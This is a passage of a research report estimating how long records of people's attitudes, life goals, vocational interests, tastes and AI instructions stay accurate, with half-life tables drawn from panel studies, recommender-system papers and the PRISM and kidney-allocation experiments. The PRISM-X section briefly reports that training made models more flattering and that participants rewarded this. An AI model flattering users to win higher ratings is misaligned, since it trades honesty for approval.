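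Education matters too, at least for politics. On more than 80% of the questions they compared, Edelmann and colleagues found that drift explained less of the variation among American college graduates than among those without a degree. For whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, drift explained almost four times as large a share of the variation among people without a degree as among graduates. They suggest that college may settle people's views, but other differences between the groups, such as age and social class, could also explain the result.

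### Estimated range

Heise's three-round method gives half-lives of 24 years for views on marijuana and 54 for views on abortion. But the abortion correlations fell so little that chance could explain the whole decline, and those views may have no half-life. The shortest times in the last row of the table use the drift in the General Social Survey as measured and assume a constant rate of decay, so they are probably too short. "Never" applies if the settled dispositions model is right, but it is based on four years of data, and Lersch's longer panels suggest that many attitudes do drift slowly. The range doesn't cover attitudes to a particular government or shifts in opinion across a whole society.

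| Record | Annual stability | Half-life | Time to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether marijuana should be legal | 0.97 | 24 years | 8 years |
| Whether abortion should be legal for any reason | 0.99 to 1 | 54 years to never | 17 years to never |
| Social and political attitudes, adults | 0.95 to 1 | 12 years to never | 4 years to never |

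## How long do goals and plans last?

A plan to buy a house ends when the person buys one, while caution, honesty or support for a fuel tax can last for life. A record of the plan may therefore become useless within a day, even though nothing deeper about the person has changed. Broader goals, such as having a successful career or helping others, have no such clear endpoint. In adults, their true stability takes roughly 12 to 33 years to fall to 0.5, and vocational interests last about as long or a little longer. How long a specific plan lasts depends mostly on the plan, so an assistant should usually tie it to a condition instead of a date.

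### How goals end

An instrumental goal, wanted only as a means to something else, ends when the person reaches it, when it becomes impossible, or when it stops serving its purpose. A user who wants a car to get to work may stop wanting one because she has bought it, because she can no longer see well enough to drive, or because her employer now lets her work from home. Her attitudes to driving, work and money could stay the same in each case.

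The usual model for things that end is a survival curve:

S(t) = exp(−λt)

Here S(t) is the share of goals still in force after t years, and λ is the rate at which the remaining goals end. The half-life, the time until half of the goals have ended, is ln 2 / λ. λ is the sum of the rates for each way a goal can end. Suppose that people applying for a demanding course succeed at a rate of 0.25 a year, become ineligible at 0.10 and lose their reason for applying at 0.15. Then λ is 0.5, so 61% of the goals are still in force after one year and 37% after two, and the half-life is 1.4 years.

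The survival curve has the same shape as a correlation that decays at a constant rate, but its values mean something different. A survival of 0.5 means that half of the records are right and half are obsolete, whereas a true stability of 0.5 means that most people's records are somewhat inaccurate but still informative. Averaging old and new answers helps with attitudes but makes no sense for a goal that has ended. A single yes-or-no question is usually enough to find out whether it has.

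The chance that a given goal will end is rarely constant over time. If a group of applicants will all get their results in ten months, and half will get a place, few of their goals will end before then. An exponential curve with a half-life of ten months would wrongly predict that 19% of them end in the first three months. *Life Goals Across Adulthood and Old Age* (Buchinger, 2023) describes a theory that predicts a similar pattern for major goals, in which people try harder as a deadline approaches and let go of the goal after the deadline passes.

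A user's list will also mix short-lived goals with long-lived ones. If half of the goals have a half-life of three months and the rest have a half-life of five years, 47% will be left after a year, and 93% of those will be long-lived. A goal the user confirms after a year is therefore likely to outlast one she first mentioned yesterday.

### Vocational interests

Vocational interests are the kinds of work and activity a person enjoys, so they can't be completed. Most researchers sort them into the psychologist John Holland's six themes: realistic (working with things or outdoors), investigative (science), artistic, social (helping people), enterprising (leading and selling) and conventional (orderly office work).

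Low and colleagues combined 66 long-running studies of vocational interests in a 2005 meta-analysis. *Age and gender differences in Brazilian adolescents' vocational interests* (2025) gives their main results. The average correlations between earlier and later interests were 0.55 to 0.58 from ages 12 to 18, 0.70 in the college years and about 0.80 from ages 25 to 30. These figures suggest that interests are more stable than personality traits. The studies covered different intervals, and longer intervals gave lower correlations, so these averages can't be converted directly into half-lives.

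*Stability of Vocational Interests Among the Intellectually Gifted From Adolescence to Adulthood* (Lubinski, Benbow and Ryan, 1995) cites an earlier study in which the typical adult's profile of interests correlated at about 0.60 with the same person's profile 12 years later. If the test had no error, the half-life would be roughly 16 years. If the test's reliability was 0.75, the correlation without test error would be 0.80 and the half-life roughly 37 years. As with values, some of the match between the two profiles comes from interests that most people share.

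Lubinski and colleagues tested the interests of 162 gifted Americans at 13 and again at 28. The median correlation for the six interest themes was 0.46, which implies a half-life of 13 years if the test had no error and 17 if its reliability was 0.85. Stability varied widely between people, with one person's two profiles correlating at 0.99 and another's at −0.71. For 42% of them, the strongest theme at 13 was still the strongest at 28, compared with 30% expected by chance. An assistant that plans a 13-year-old's education around her favourite subject area is therefore relying on rather weak evidence. The study may understate stability in other teenagers, because nearly everyone in it liked science and the correlation for investigative interests was only 0.21.

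Average interests change little as people age. A 2018 meta-analysis of 49 studies by Hoff and colleagues found that they fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation in middle school, recovered most of that in high school and then hardly changed. A record of a whole population's interests should therefore stay accurate for a long time if the mix of people stays the same.

Old records of people's interests also remain useful for prediction, though researchers have seldom checked whether the same is true of other preferences. DeJong (2026), in *New study*, describes research in which the interests of more than 8,000 adults predicted important outcomes in their lives over the following 11 years. Schultz, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Vocational interests across 20 years of adulthood*, found that interests were strongly stable over two decades, though they changed more in some people,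 such as those who had lost a job.

### Life goals from college to midlife

Major life goals are more specific than values and broader than plans. In *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife*, Atherton and colleagues (2020) studied the goals of the students from the personality research mentioned earlier. In their first week at Berkeley in 1992, 508 students rated how important various goals were to them, and 251 of them did so again at about 40.

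The correlations in the next table are corrected for measurement error. As in the earlier check on these students' personalities, the last column is the product of the correlations over the two shorter intervals.

| Goals | 18 to 22 | 22 to 40 | 18 to 40 | 18 to 40 if only the answer at 22 mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Family and relationships | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
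| Aesthetic (being creative) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Political (having influence) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Social (helping others) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Hedonistic (having fun) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Economic (career and wealth) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The average stability of life goals fell to 0.49 over 22 years, so an 18-year-old's goals have a half-life of about 22 years, whatever the shape of the curve. Accuracy falls much faster at first. If stability fell at a constant rate during college, it reached 0.8 after about 16 months for political goals and four years for religious ones.

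Economic goals differ from the others in the last column. The observed 0.36 is close to 0.33, so once you know how much someone cared about career and wealth at 22, their answer from 18 adds almost nothing, and an assistant could overwrite it. For family goals, the answer from 18 predicted the answer at 40 as well as it predicted the answer at 22, which is a reason to keep it and combine it with newer ones. With 251 people, though, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1.

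Every type of goal became less important on average between the ages of 18 and 40. Political and aesthetic goals fell by about 0.4 standard deviations and family goals by 0.13. Old records therefore tend to overstate how important almost any goal still is to people. Atherton and colleagues suggest that people drop goals that compete for their time, and that by midlife they have reached some goals and it is too late to reach others.

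Other studies find life goals slightly less stable than traits. In one cited by Atherton and colleagues, correlations over two years were 0.40 to 0.64 for goals and 0.65 to 0.75 for traits. *Nature and Nurture of the Interplay* (Bleidorn, Kandler and colleagues, 2010) found a smaller gap among middle-aged twins. Measurement error may explain some of the difference, since questionnaires often cover a goal with only two or three questions.

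The German Socio-Economic Panel includes people aged 16 and over. World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists results for 3,553 of its members from a 2008 study by Headey. Their ratings in 1995 and 2004 correlated at 0.49 for both success and family goals, and at 0.41 for altruistic goals. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 to 0.7, similar to that of Berkeley's family and hedonistic scales, the half-life is 17 to 31 years for success and family goals and 12 to 16 years for altruistic goals. The Berkeley correlations between ages 22 and 40 give half-lives of 15 to 33 years, depending on the type of goal.

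### Children, careers and personal projects

The correlations for family goals can't show how long an intention to have a child lasts, because they are based on ratings of importance, and people can rate a goal as important without intending to pursue it. In the German panel, having children remained important to people on average even after they had had children or had become too old to. A woman who gives the goal the highest rating at 30 and again at 50 counts as perfectly stable, but at 50 she no longer wants help planning a pregnancy.

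An assistant that keeps acting on such an intention after it has lapsed might do harm. Buchinger followed 562 members of the panel from early adulthood until the women were at least 40 and the men at least 50. Among those who never had children, people who had made having them a high priority when young had worse mental health in midlife, and those who came to care less about it grew more satisfied with their lives. Caring less may not have caused the improvement. But an assistant that kept reminding a childless user of the family she planned at 25 would make it harder for her to let go of that plan.

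Career plans can stop matching the interests they were based on. *Stability and change in interests*, a study of American students from grade 8 to grade 12, found that interests were fairly stable, but that they matched the students' career choices more closely at first and then less closely. By grade 12, the students' interests had become less focused on people, while their career choices had become more focused on people. A profile entry such as "she enjoys teaching" will probably stay accurate longer than "she wants to be a head teacher".

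Evidence on smaller, self-chosen goals is harder to use. *Studying the Motivated Agent Through Time* collected goals from 145 young adults three times over three years, and from 163 midlife adults every year for four years. Both groups were moderately consistent, but the researchers compared categories of goals, such as health, travel and finance. Someone who gave up on running a marathon and decided to quit smoking instead would still have a health goal. The study shows that people keep caring about the same areas of life, but it doesn't show how many of their original goals they kept.

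### An instruction that ends on a condition

Suppose a user tells an assistant to help him get into medical school, because he wants to care for sick people. Several events could mean the instruction no longer applies, or seem to.

| Event | Has the instruction ended? | How the assistant could find out |
|---|---|---|
| He gets his first offer | No, he may want help with other schools | His messages or email |
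| He accepts a place | Yes | His messages or email |
| Every school rejects him this year | Only if he won't reapply | Ask once the decisions are out |
| He has no attempts left at a required exam | Yes, unless some schools don't require it | Exam results and the schools' rules |
| He has to look after a sick parent for a year | No, but he may want to pause | Ask when he mentions it |
| He dislikes the work on a hospital placement | Probably | Ask after the placement |
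| He decides to train as a nurse | Yes, though he still wants to care for the sick | He says so |

An expiry date would handle most of these goals badly. If the assistant drops an applicant's instruction after two years and he accepts a place after eight months, it could go on suggesting practice questions for another 16 months. If he is rejected and reapplies, it might stop helping a few weeks before his second round of interviews. A better instruction would be "help me apply until I accept a place or tell you I've stopped, and check with me after each round of decisions", because it is fairly clear when that is over, even though nobody knows in advance how long it will last.

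The assistant still has to notice that the condition has been met. In the tests described earlier, Chao and colleagues found that AI systems often miss a change that nobody states directly, and a user's emails may not show that he has lost interest. Scheduled events such as results day are good times to ask him. The assistant should also store the reason for the instruction. If the user switches to nursing, the assistant can drop the medical school applications, but his wish to care for sick people may guide its help for decades.

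### Do broad goals outlast narrow ones?

For instrumental goals the answer follows from the definition. If someone wants a narrow goal only for the sake of a broad one, the narrow goal ends whenever the broad one does, and it can also end for reasons of its own:

λ(narrow) = λ(broad) + λ(own)

A narrow goal can't outlast the broader goal it serves unless the person comes to want it for itself, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and keeps running after losing the weight.

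Without that dependence, breadth seems to matter much less. Lubinski and colleagues compared the six broad themes with 23 narrower interests, such as writing, agriculture and teaching. The median correlation over 15 years was 0.46 for the broad themes and 0.44 for the narrower interests. Among the Berkeley students, wanting to marry and have children was more stable than the vaguer aim of helping others, and the same was true in the German panel. Personality is a partial exception, since narrow traits were less stable than broad ones in the meta-analysis described earlier.

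How broad a goal is may affect when it changes. In *Codevelopment of Life Goals and the Big Five Personality Traits across Adulthood*, Buchinger, Entringer and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 55,040 members of the German panel over 13 years. Changes in broad goals, such as self-fulfilment, were linked to personality changes throughout life, but for specific goals, such as having children, the link was stronger in young and middle adulthood than later.

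The claim is right about plans that have an end point but mostly unsupported for interests and life goals. To estimate how long an entry will last, an assistant should first check whether the user could ever finish what it describes. "Get fit for the race in May" and "stay fit" are about equally narrow, but only the first has an obvious expiry.

### Ranges for interests, life goals and plans

The adult range for interests relies on one correlation over 12 years and a guess about the test's reliability, and the range for 13-year-olds comes from a small gifted sample. For life goals, the Berkeley and German results agree fairly well, although half of the Berkeley students dropped out of the study. The estimated times for adults' stability to fall to 0.8 assume a constant rate of decay, so they are probably too long if stability falls fastest in the first few years.

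The evidence is thinnest for instrumental goals. The studies above measured how important goals were or which category they belonged to, and none gives the rate at which people abandon specific plans. The last row is therefore an assumption based on how long ordinary plans take, from booking a holiday to earning a professional qualification.

| Record | Annual stability | Half-life | Time to 0.8 |
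|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational interests, adults | 0.96 to 0.98 | 16 to 37 years | 5 to 12 years |
| Vocational interests, age 13 | 0.95 to 0.96 | 13 to 17 years | 4 to 5 years |
| Major life goals, adults | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12 to 33 years | 4 to 11 years |
| Major life goals, age 18 | 0.84 to 0.95 during college | About 22 years on average | 1 to 4 years |
| Instrumental goals | Does not apply | Weeks to a few years, until an event ends the goal | Depends on the plan's timetable |

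## How long do tastes last?

Tastes, such as how much someone likes a given film or style of music, seem to last about as long as attitudes and life goals, with a half-life of at least five years and perhaps several decades. What people play, watch and buy changes quickly, but much of that change comes from passing appetite, careless rating or a change in what is on offer. Passing an exam ends the wish to pass it, but a user who likes hot curries still likes them after eating one, although they may not want another for a week.

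### A week of children's songs

A user who normally listens to jazz might play children's songs for a week. Her music app would record the same plays whatever the reason, but the right response depends on the reason.

| What happened | How the app could tell | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency: she put one on as a joke and let the app carry on | Jazz returns the next week | Treat the week as a small part of a long record |
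| Boredom: she is tired of her usual albums and would play almost anything else | She has been skipping old favourites for a while | Rest those albums, then offer them again |
| Changed circumstances: her young niece is staying | The songs stop at the niece's bedtime | Play them during the visit and leave the jazz profile alone |
| Lasting change: she now teaches at a nursery and has grown fond of them | She still plays them months later, even when alone | Add them to the profile |

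Mistaking the niece's visit for a lasting change is worse than the opposite mistake. The user may get nursery rhymes for months, whereas mistaking a lasting change for a visit only delays the profile's update. Asking the user "are these for you?" would rule out the niece, but it wouldn't separate a passing whim from a new taste.

### Inconsistent ratings

People disagree with themselves even about things that haven't changed. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (Sizov, 2017) describes an experiment in which people rated the same film trailers several times. Only 35% were consistent, about half gave two different ratings, and 15% gave three or more. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) studies the same kind of inconsistency in ratings of whole films.

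The best long-run data come from MovieLens, a film recommendation website. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found 1,444 cases in which a member had rated the same film twice, typically three years apart. The two ratings were identical only 49% of the time, but most of the differences must have been small, because the ratings correlated at 0.86. Even if every difference was a real change of taste, that correlation gives tastes a half-life of 14 years, assuming a constant rate of decay. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.9, the half-life is 46 years, and if their reliability was 0.86, tastes hadn't changed at all.

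Members' memory of their first ratings can't explain much of the match, because the ratings also matched for films they had apparently forgotten. In 176 cases, members said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated more than a year earlier. The rating they expected to give it correlated at 0.79 with the one they had given.

Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that two ratings can agree even when personal taste contributes little, because some films are better than others and some members rate everything generously. A standard recommendation algorithm predicted the old ratings of these films just as well (0.80) without access to them. If lasting differences between films and between members account for half of the variation in ratings, the rest, a member's own taste for a particular film, would have correlated at only 0.72 over three years. That gives a half-life of about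 six years if the ratings contain no error.

Studies of pictures avoid part of this problem because researchers can ask each person to rank the same small set. In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank four sets of eight paintings or photographs, and to rank each set again two weeks later. The last column below gives an estimate of the correlation between the two rankings, assuming that large and small changes in rank were mixed in the same proportions as in random rankings.

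| Age | People | Average move per picture | Correlation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 2.1 places | 0.4 |
| 7 to 9 | 9 | 1.2 places | 0.8 |
| 11 to 16 | 11 | 1.3 places | 0.7 |
| 20 to 22 | 16 | 1.1 places | 0.8 |
| 30 and over | 12 | 1.2 places | 0.8 |
| Elderly (average 74) | 15 | 1.7 places | 0.6 |

Random rankings would differ by 2.6 places per picture, so the youngest children did only somewhat better than chance. Pugach and colleagues conclude that taste is steadiest in early to middle adulthood. They suggest that steady taste may depend on cognitive control, the ability to adapt one's thinking to the situation, which follows a similar path over life. But the groups are tiny. Two weeks is also a short time for anyone's taste to change, so the table is probably better evidence that very young and very old people give noisier answers than that their tastes go out of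 date sooner.

Memory doesn't seem to explain why picture rankings stay steady either. In earlier research that Pugach and colleagues review, people with dementia were about as consistent as healthy people of the same age for many kinds of picture, although people with Alzheimer's disease remembered the images much less well. The review also reports that students' ratings of facial attractiveness correlated at 0.74 after a week, and nine adults' preferences among geometric shapes correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 after about five months. The tasks differ too much to estimate a half-life, but most of the disagreement seems to appear within the first week.

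### Boredom and renewed appetite

A listener can tire of a song and still like it. According to *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), a study of music streaming, interest in a song usually starts low, rises as the song becomes familiar and gradually declines as the listener tires of it. *Ex2Vec* (2023) found a matching pattern in the time between plays. For most songs, the gaps stayed fairly steady for a while and then slowly lengthened. An app that treated a lengthening gap as dislike would delete songs when the user only needed a rest from them.

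Only longer records can show whether interest returns. *Before They Were Cool* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used histories from 2005 to 2013 on Last.fm, a service that logs every song its users play, to follow fans who had played an artist at least ten times. Among fans of artists with no sudden rise in popularity, 29.1% of those still listening didn't play the artist once in the next six months. At that rate, about half of the fans would be gone after a year if nobody ever came back.

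But 25.0% of the fans who had stopped listening played the artist again within six months. If the rates of stopping and returning stayed constant, the share of fans listening in any half-year would settle at about 46% instead of falling to zero. The true figure is probably lower, since someone who stopped five years ago is presumably less likely to return than someone who stopped recently.

The same study shows that a lapsed taste can return with little prompting. It looked at 78 artists who suddenly gained listeners without releasing anything new, for example because a film had used one of their songs. Of these artists' lapsed fans, 29.6% returned within six months. Many of them had presumably liked the artist all along and needed only a reminder, so a music profile should keep old favourites so that they can be recommended again from time to time.

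### Changed options and circumstances

Holiday bookings seem at first to show that tastes change very quickly. *SIFT* (Dabriwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the search filters that the same Airbnb guests used in two separate years, matched for season. The most-used filter changed for 60% to 65% of guests. On average, 2.65 of a guest's top five filters were the same in both years.

Some of this reflects family life more than taste. Some guests' most-used filter was for a crib, which they hadn't searched for at all in the previous year, and others started to ask for more bedrooms. They may have wanted the same kind of holiday as before, with a baby. An assistant that knew about the baby could have predicted both the change and when the family would stop needing the crib.

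Any record that keeps only a person's top few items, such as a list of favourites, also exaggerates change. If a guest picks "pool" six times and "wifi" five times one year, then "pool" five times and "wifi" six times the next, their top filter has changed even though their behaviour is almost the same.

The available items can change as well. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a filter for Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles and other content. The filter removes items that newer ones have replaced and items that are no longer timely. Because it assesses only the items, Google reduced users' complaints about stale content by 54.9% without updating its record of anyone's tastes.

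A user may turn down a curry because she ate one last night, because the local restaurant has a new cook, or because she is pregnant and the smell makes her ill. Curry could still be her favourite food in each case, so a refused suggestion is weak evidence for deleting it from her recorded preferences.

### How quickly old data lose their value

Companies that recommend things have to decide how long to rely on people's past behaviour. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes a shopping system that ignores clicks after 30 days, and carts and favourites after 90, but keeps all purchases. The paper says old clicks no longer reflect what the buyer wants. Together with another change to the training data, this raised the share of later purchases found among the system's top 50 suggestions from 28.8% to 29.5%. The gain is small, and the engineers chose the 30- and 90-day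 cutoffs, so these are not measurements of how long tastes last.

*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) measures the loss directly for search advertising at Yandex, the Russian internet company. Its system uses a stored summary of each user's behaviour to improve predictions of which ads people will click. A summary five days old gave 0.38 percentage points less improvement than a fresh one, while a model that had gone six months without retraining gave 3.40 points less. The paper concludes that retraining the model matters much more than refreshing the summaries. Per day, though, the summaries lost about four times as much as the model. Much of that early loss probably comes from short-lived intent, such as shopping for a washing machine, which ends when the user buys one.

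Older behaviour was still useful. When the Yandex system could draw on a summary of up to about 8,000 past events as well as the latest 200, the improvement in its predictions rose from 7.0% to 12.3%. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) had similarly found that two recommenders did worse when trained on shorter, more recent stretches of data. Recent data are closer to what the user wants now, but using them alone means having less data, which adds noise.

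*ELBO_TDS* (2025), an analysis of a large recommender system's data, reports that short-term fluctuations were prominent but didn't accumulate much over time. Answers about political attitudes follow much the same pattern. But the click data mix changes in users' tastes with changes in the items, so they can't be used to estimate a half-life for either.

### Styles, artists and songs

*From death metal to R&B?* (2010) compares broad and narrow tastes in the same 236 Dutch adolescents and young adults. Participants named their three favourite artists and rated a range of genres three times in 21 months. The researchers combined the genres into five broad styles, such as rock and dance. The correlations measure how stable each person's profile of tastes was.

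| Taste | Consistency over up to 21 months | Half-life if there is no error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite artists | High turnover | Can't be calculated |
| Genres | 0.41 to 0.67 | 1.4 to 3 years |
| Broad styles | 0.77 to 0.86 | 5 to 8 years |

Broad tastes look two or three times as durable as tastes for single genres, but random error could explain the whole difference. Each style combines several genre ratings, which reduces the error. If single genre ratings correlate at 0.54 over time, the middle of their range, the average of three or four that reflect the same underlying taste would correlate at about 0.8, even if that taste is no more stable. Turnover in favourite artists may not reflect a change in taste either, because someone who likes 20 artists about equally may name a different three each month.

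The assistant can still use broad tastes when the options change. Knowing that someone likes jazz helps with an album that came out yesterday, while a list of their favourite songs from 2015 helps only indirectly. But a general record is no substitute for asking about a particular item. Chen and colleagues asked MovieLens members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Adding a member's guess about a film to what the recommenders could work out from past ratings cut the squared error of the predicted ratings by 26%. The member's earlier guesses about other films couldn't replace the guess about that film. Guesses also kept much of their value, correlating at 0.69 with ratings given at least a day later and 0.59 with ratings given at least six months later, though the second figure rests on 92 cases.

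Music taste seems to settle with age. Older participants in the Dutch study were more consistent, and the study concludes that taste is already well developed in early adolescence and keeps firming up into early adulthood. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) found that younger Last.fm users listened broadly to current popular music, while older users had more personal habits. A pooled record of what is popular would therefore be more accurate for a 20-year-old than for a 60-year-old, whose own listening history is a better guide.

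Some tastes last most of a lifetime. The University of Jyväskylä reports in *Global study shows why the songs from our teens leave a lasting mark on us* (2025) that the music people find most moving tends to date from their teens, peaking at around age 17, and can stay meaningful for decades. This doesn't show how long a typical teenage favourite lasts, because a list of songs that still matter leaves out the ones people have forgotten.

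### Do tastes go stale fastest?

The belief is right about what people choose next but probably wrong about what they like. Film ratings made three years apart correlated at 0.86. Removing differences in film quality and rater generosity lowers this to about 0.72, if they account for half of the variation. The values of the Dutch adults described earlier correlated at 0.525 over the same period. Values are measured with more error, so this doesn't prove that tastes outlast values. But after accounting for error, there is no good evidence that liking for films or music fades sooner than values, attitudes or life goals.

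In the first two rows below, the shortest times assume that every inconsistent answer is a real change, and the longest assume a reliability of 0.9, which is a guess. The range for general tastes comes from young people, so adults' tastes probably last longer. The last row shows the share of fans still playing an artist, assuming that nobody who stops starts again, so it measures a habit and understates how long people like the artist. None of the ranges covers food, where illness or pregnancy can change what someone enjoys within days.

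| Record | Annual stability | Half-life | Time to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tastes (styles of music), adolescents and young adults | 0.86 to 0.97 | 5 to 27 years | 1.5 to 9 years |
| Particular tastes (liking for a given film) | 0.90 to 0.98 | 6 to 46 years | 2 to 15 years |
| Habit of playing a given artist | Does not apply | 1 year | 4 months |

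## How long do people's instructions and moral choices for an AI last?

The one test that spans years suggests that people's general instructions for an AI last fairly well, with a half-life somewhere between 2 and 15 years. Those instructions could still go out of date quickly as people gain experience, because most have had only a few years to find out how they want an AI to behave, compared with decades to find out which films they like. Single judgments, such as which of two patients an AI should put first, are less dependable. People often reverse them within days, mostly in close cases, and researchers can't yet tell how often a reversal means a change of mind.

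### Instructions after 22 months

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues recontacted 530 PRISM participants and showed them the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023. Although 92% agreed that the instructions still represented their preferences, 46.8% edited them when invited to.

Either result gives a half-life if the share of texts that are still accurate falls at a constant rate, as the survival curve for goals does.

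| Sign that the text is still accurate | Share after 22 months (reported) | Half-life (calculated) | Time until one text in five is out of date (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer agrees with it | 92% | 15 years | 5 years |
| The writer leaves it unchanged | 53% | 2 years | 8 months |

At least 206 of the 248 people who edited their text had agreed minutes earlier that it still represented them, so agreeing and editing measure different things.

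The 15-year figure is probably too long. Participants saw their own words before judging them, which makes it easy to agree, and the question came at the end of an experiment that took 52 minutes on average. A stricter test would ask people to write new instructions first and then compare the two texts. That test would also have errors, since people might leave something out just because they didn't think of it that day.

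The two-year figure is almost certainly too short, because an edit doesn't always mean the old text was wrong. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the edits into nine kinds, and one person's changes could include several. The table groups the kinds by what they mean for an assistant that kept using the old text. The examples are invented and start from the instruction "never soften bad news".

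| Kind of edit | Example | Was the old text out of date? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | She fixes a spelling mistake | No |
| New requirement about accuracy, safety, tone, personalisation or format | "And cite your sources" | No, but it was incomplete |
| Exception to a rule | "Unless I'm ill" | Only when she is ill |
| Different rules for different situations | "Be blunt about my work and gentle about my family" | Only on family matters |
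| Rule removed or replaced | "Break bad news gently" | Yes |

Editors changed an average of 121 characters, or about 20 words, in texts only two to five sentences long. Kirk and colleagues call these edits small, but 20 words are enough to reverse an instruction.

The study also lacks a short-term comparison. Some people would have edited their text the next day just because they saw a better way to word it. If 40% would have done so, lasting change explains only the drop in unedited texts from 60% to 53%, and the half-life is about 11 years.

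The people who came back may not be typical either. About a third of the original 1,500 returned, and they resembled the full group in gender, education and region. But 26% were 55 or over, compared with 20% of the full group, and older adults' traits and values tend to change more slowly than young people's. People willing to do a second long study about AI may also have had clearer views on AI from the start.

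On the other hand, people had good reason to change their instructions during these two years. The share of the 530 who used an AI daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. About 100 of them had therefore written instructions for a kind of system they had never tried. Instructions from today's experienced users may last longer, unless AI systems take on tasks that the instructions don't cover, such as spending the user's money.

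Across the whole group, the topics of the instructions hardly changed. Kirk and colleagues sorted them into 20 clusters, such as honesty, politeness and citing sources. Only the wish for guidance tailored to the user became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of people to 49.8%. A pooled record of what people want from an AI therefore seems to stay accurate. But the comparison is biased towards stability, because the 2025 texts are edited copies of the 2023 ones and more than half are identical. People might have raised different topics if they had started from scratch.

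### Models trained on the old ratings

The blind comparison of models in *PRISM-X* measures how much the 2023 ratings still helped in 2025. Participants picked the best of four models' responses to their opening prompt, then talked to all four models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

| Model | How often people picked its first response | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
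| Trained on the old ratings, with individual settings | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained on the old ratings, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Generic | 22.0% | |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

The result in the last row is more likely due to response length than to written profiles going out of date faster than ratings. Models with a written description gave the shortest responses. Once Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, people were no longer significantly less likely to choose these models than the generic one. Length also explains part of the trained models' advantage, especially for the model without individual settings.

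Much of what the trained models learned may hardly depend on the year. Training made their responses longer, more specific, more flattering and more like a friend's, and participants rewarded all of these qualities in 2025. The individual settings, the more personal part of the record, added only 1.5 points. Their advantage may have been larger in 2023 and shrunk over the two years, or they may never have added much. Testing the same models in 2023 would have shown which.

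### Who should get the kidney?

Researchers have studied moral choices more closely, but only over days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people pairs of invented kidney patients and asked which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs, and sessions were about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, which for most of them fell within about a week.

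Response stability is the share of times a person gives their usual answer when shown the same pair repeatedly. Someone who chose Patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8, and the lowest possible value is 0.5. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Two answers from the same person can differ more often than that, because either may be the unusual one. For the least stable pair, they would differ between 20% and 32% of the time, depending on how evenly the inconsistency is spread across people.

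Answers to harder cases were less stable. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four features favoured each. People who weighed more features were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, since it depends on how people decide. But noise would produce much the same pattern, because a small random influence is more likely to change a close decision than an easy one.

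*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, found a similar contrast in two experiments with up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covered 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second. Participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, and 86% to 90% of the time when opinion was divided. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because in the second experiment people took longer over their unusual answers to the divisive pairs than over their usual ones. This inconsistency makes it harder to train an AI on such choices, because close cases are the most informative about how a person weighs one feature against another.

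### Changes in how people decide

Someone can waver on a few pairs and still decide in the same general way, so Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in a session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 random pairs. If a is the share of pairs on which the two predictions agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

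model stability = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Two models that agree on 80% of pairs, when they would agree on 50% by chance, have a model stability of 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

Part of the disagreement between models comes from the method. Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and models fitted to different sessions of their choices still agreed on only 89% of pairs. Models of real people in the same experiment agreed on 80%. Having too few choices to learn from could therefore explain more than half of the disagreement between models of real people.

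Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on the feature they cared about most |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | The same, but they began by weighing more features |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Little, and they went on weighing many features |
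| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | The importance they gave to each feature kept shifting |

### How fast a trained model loses accuracy

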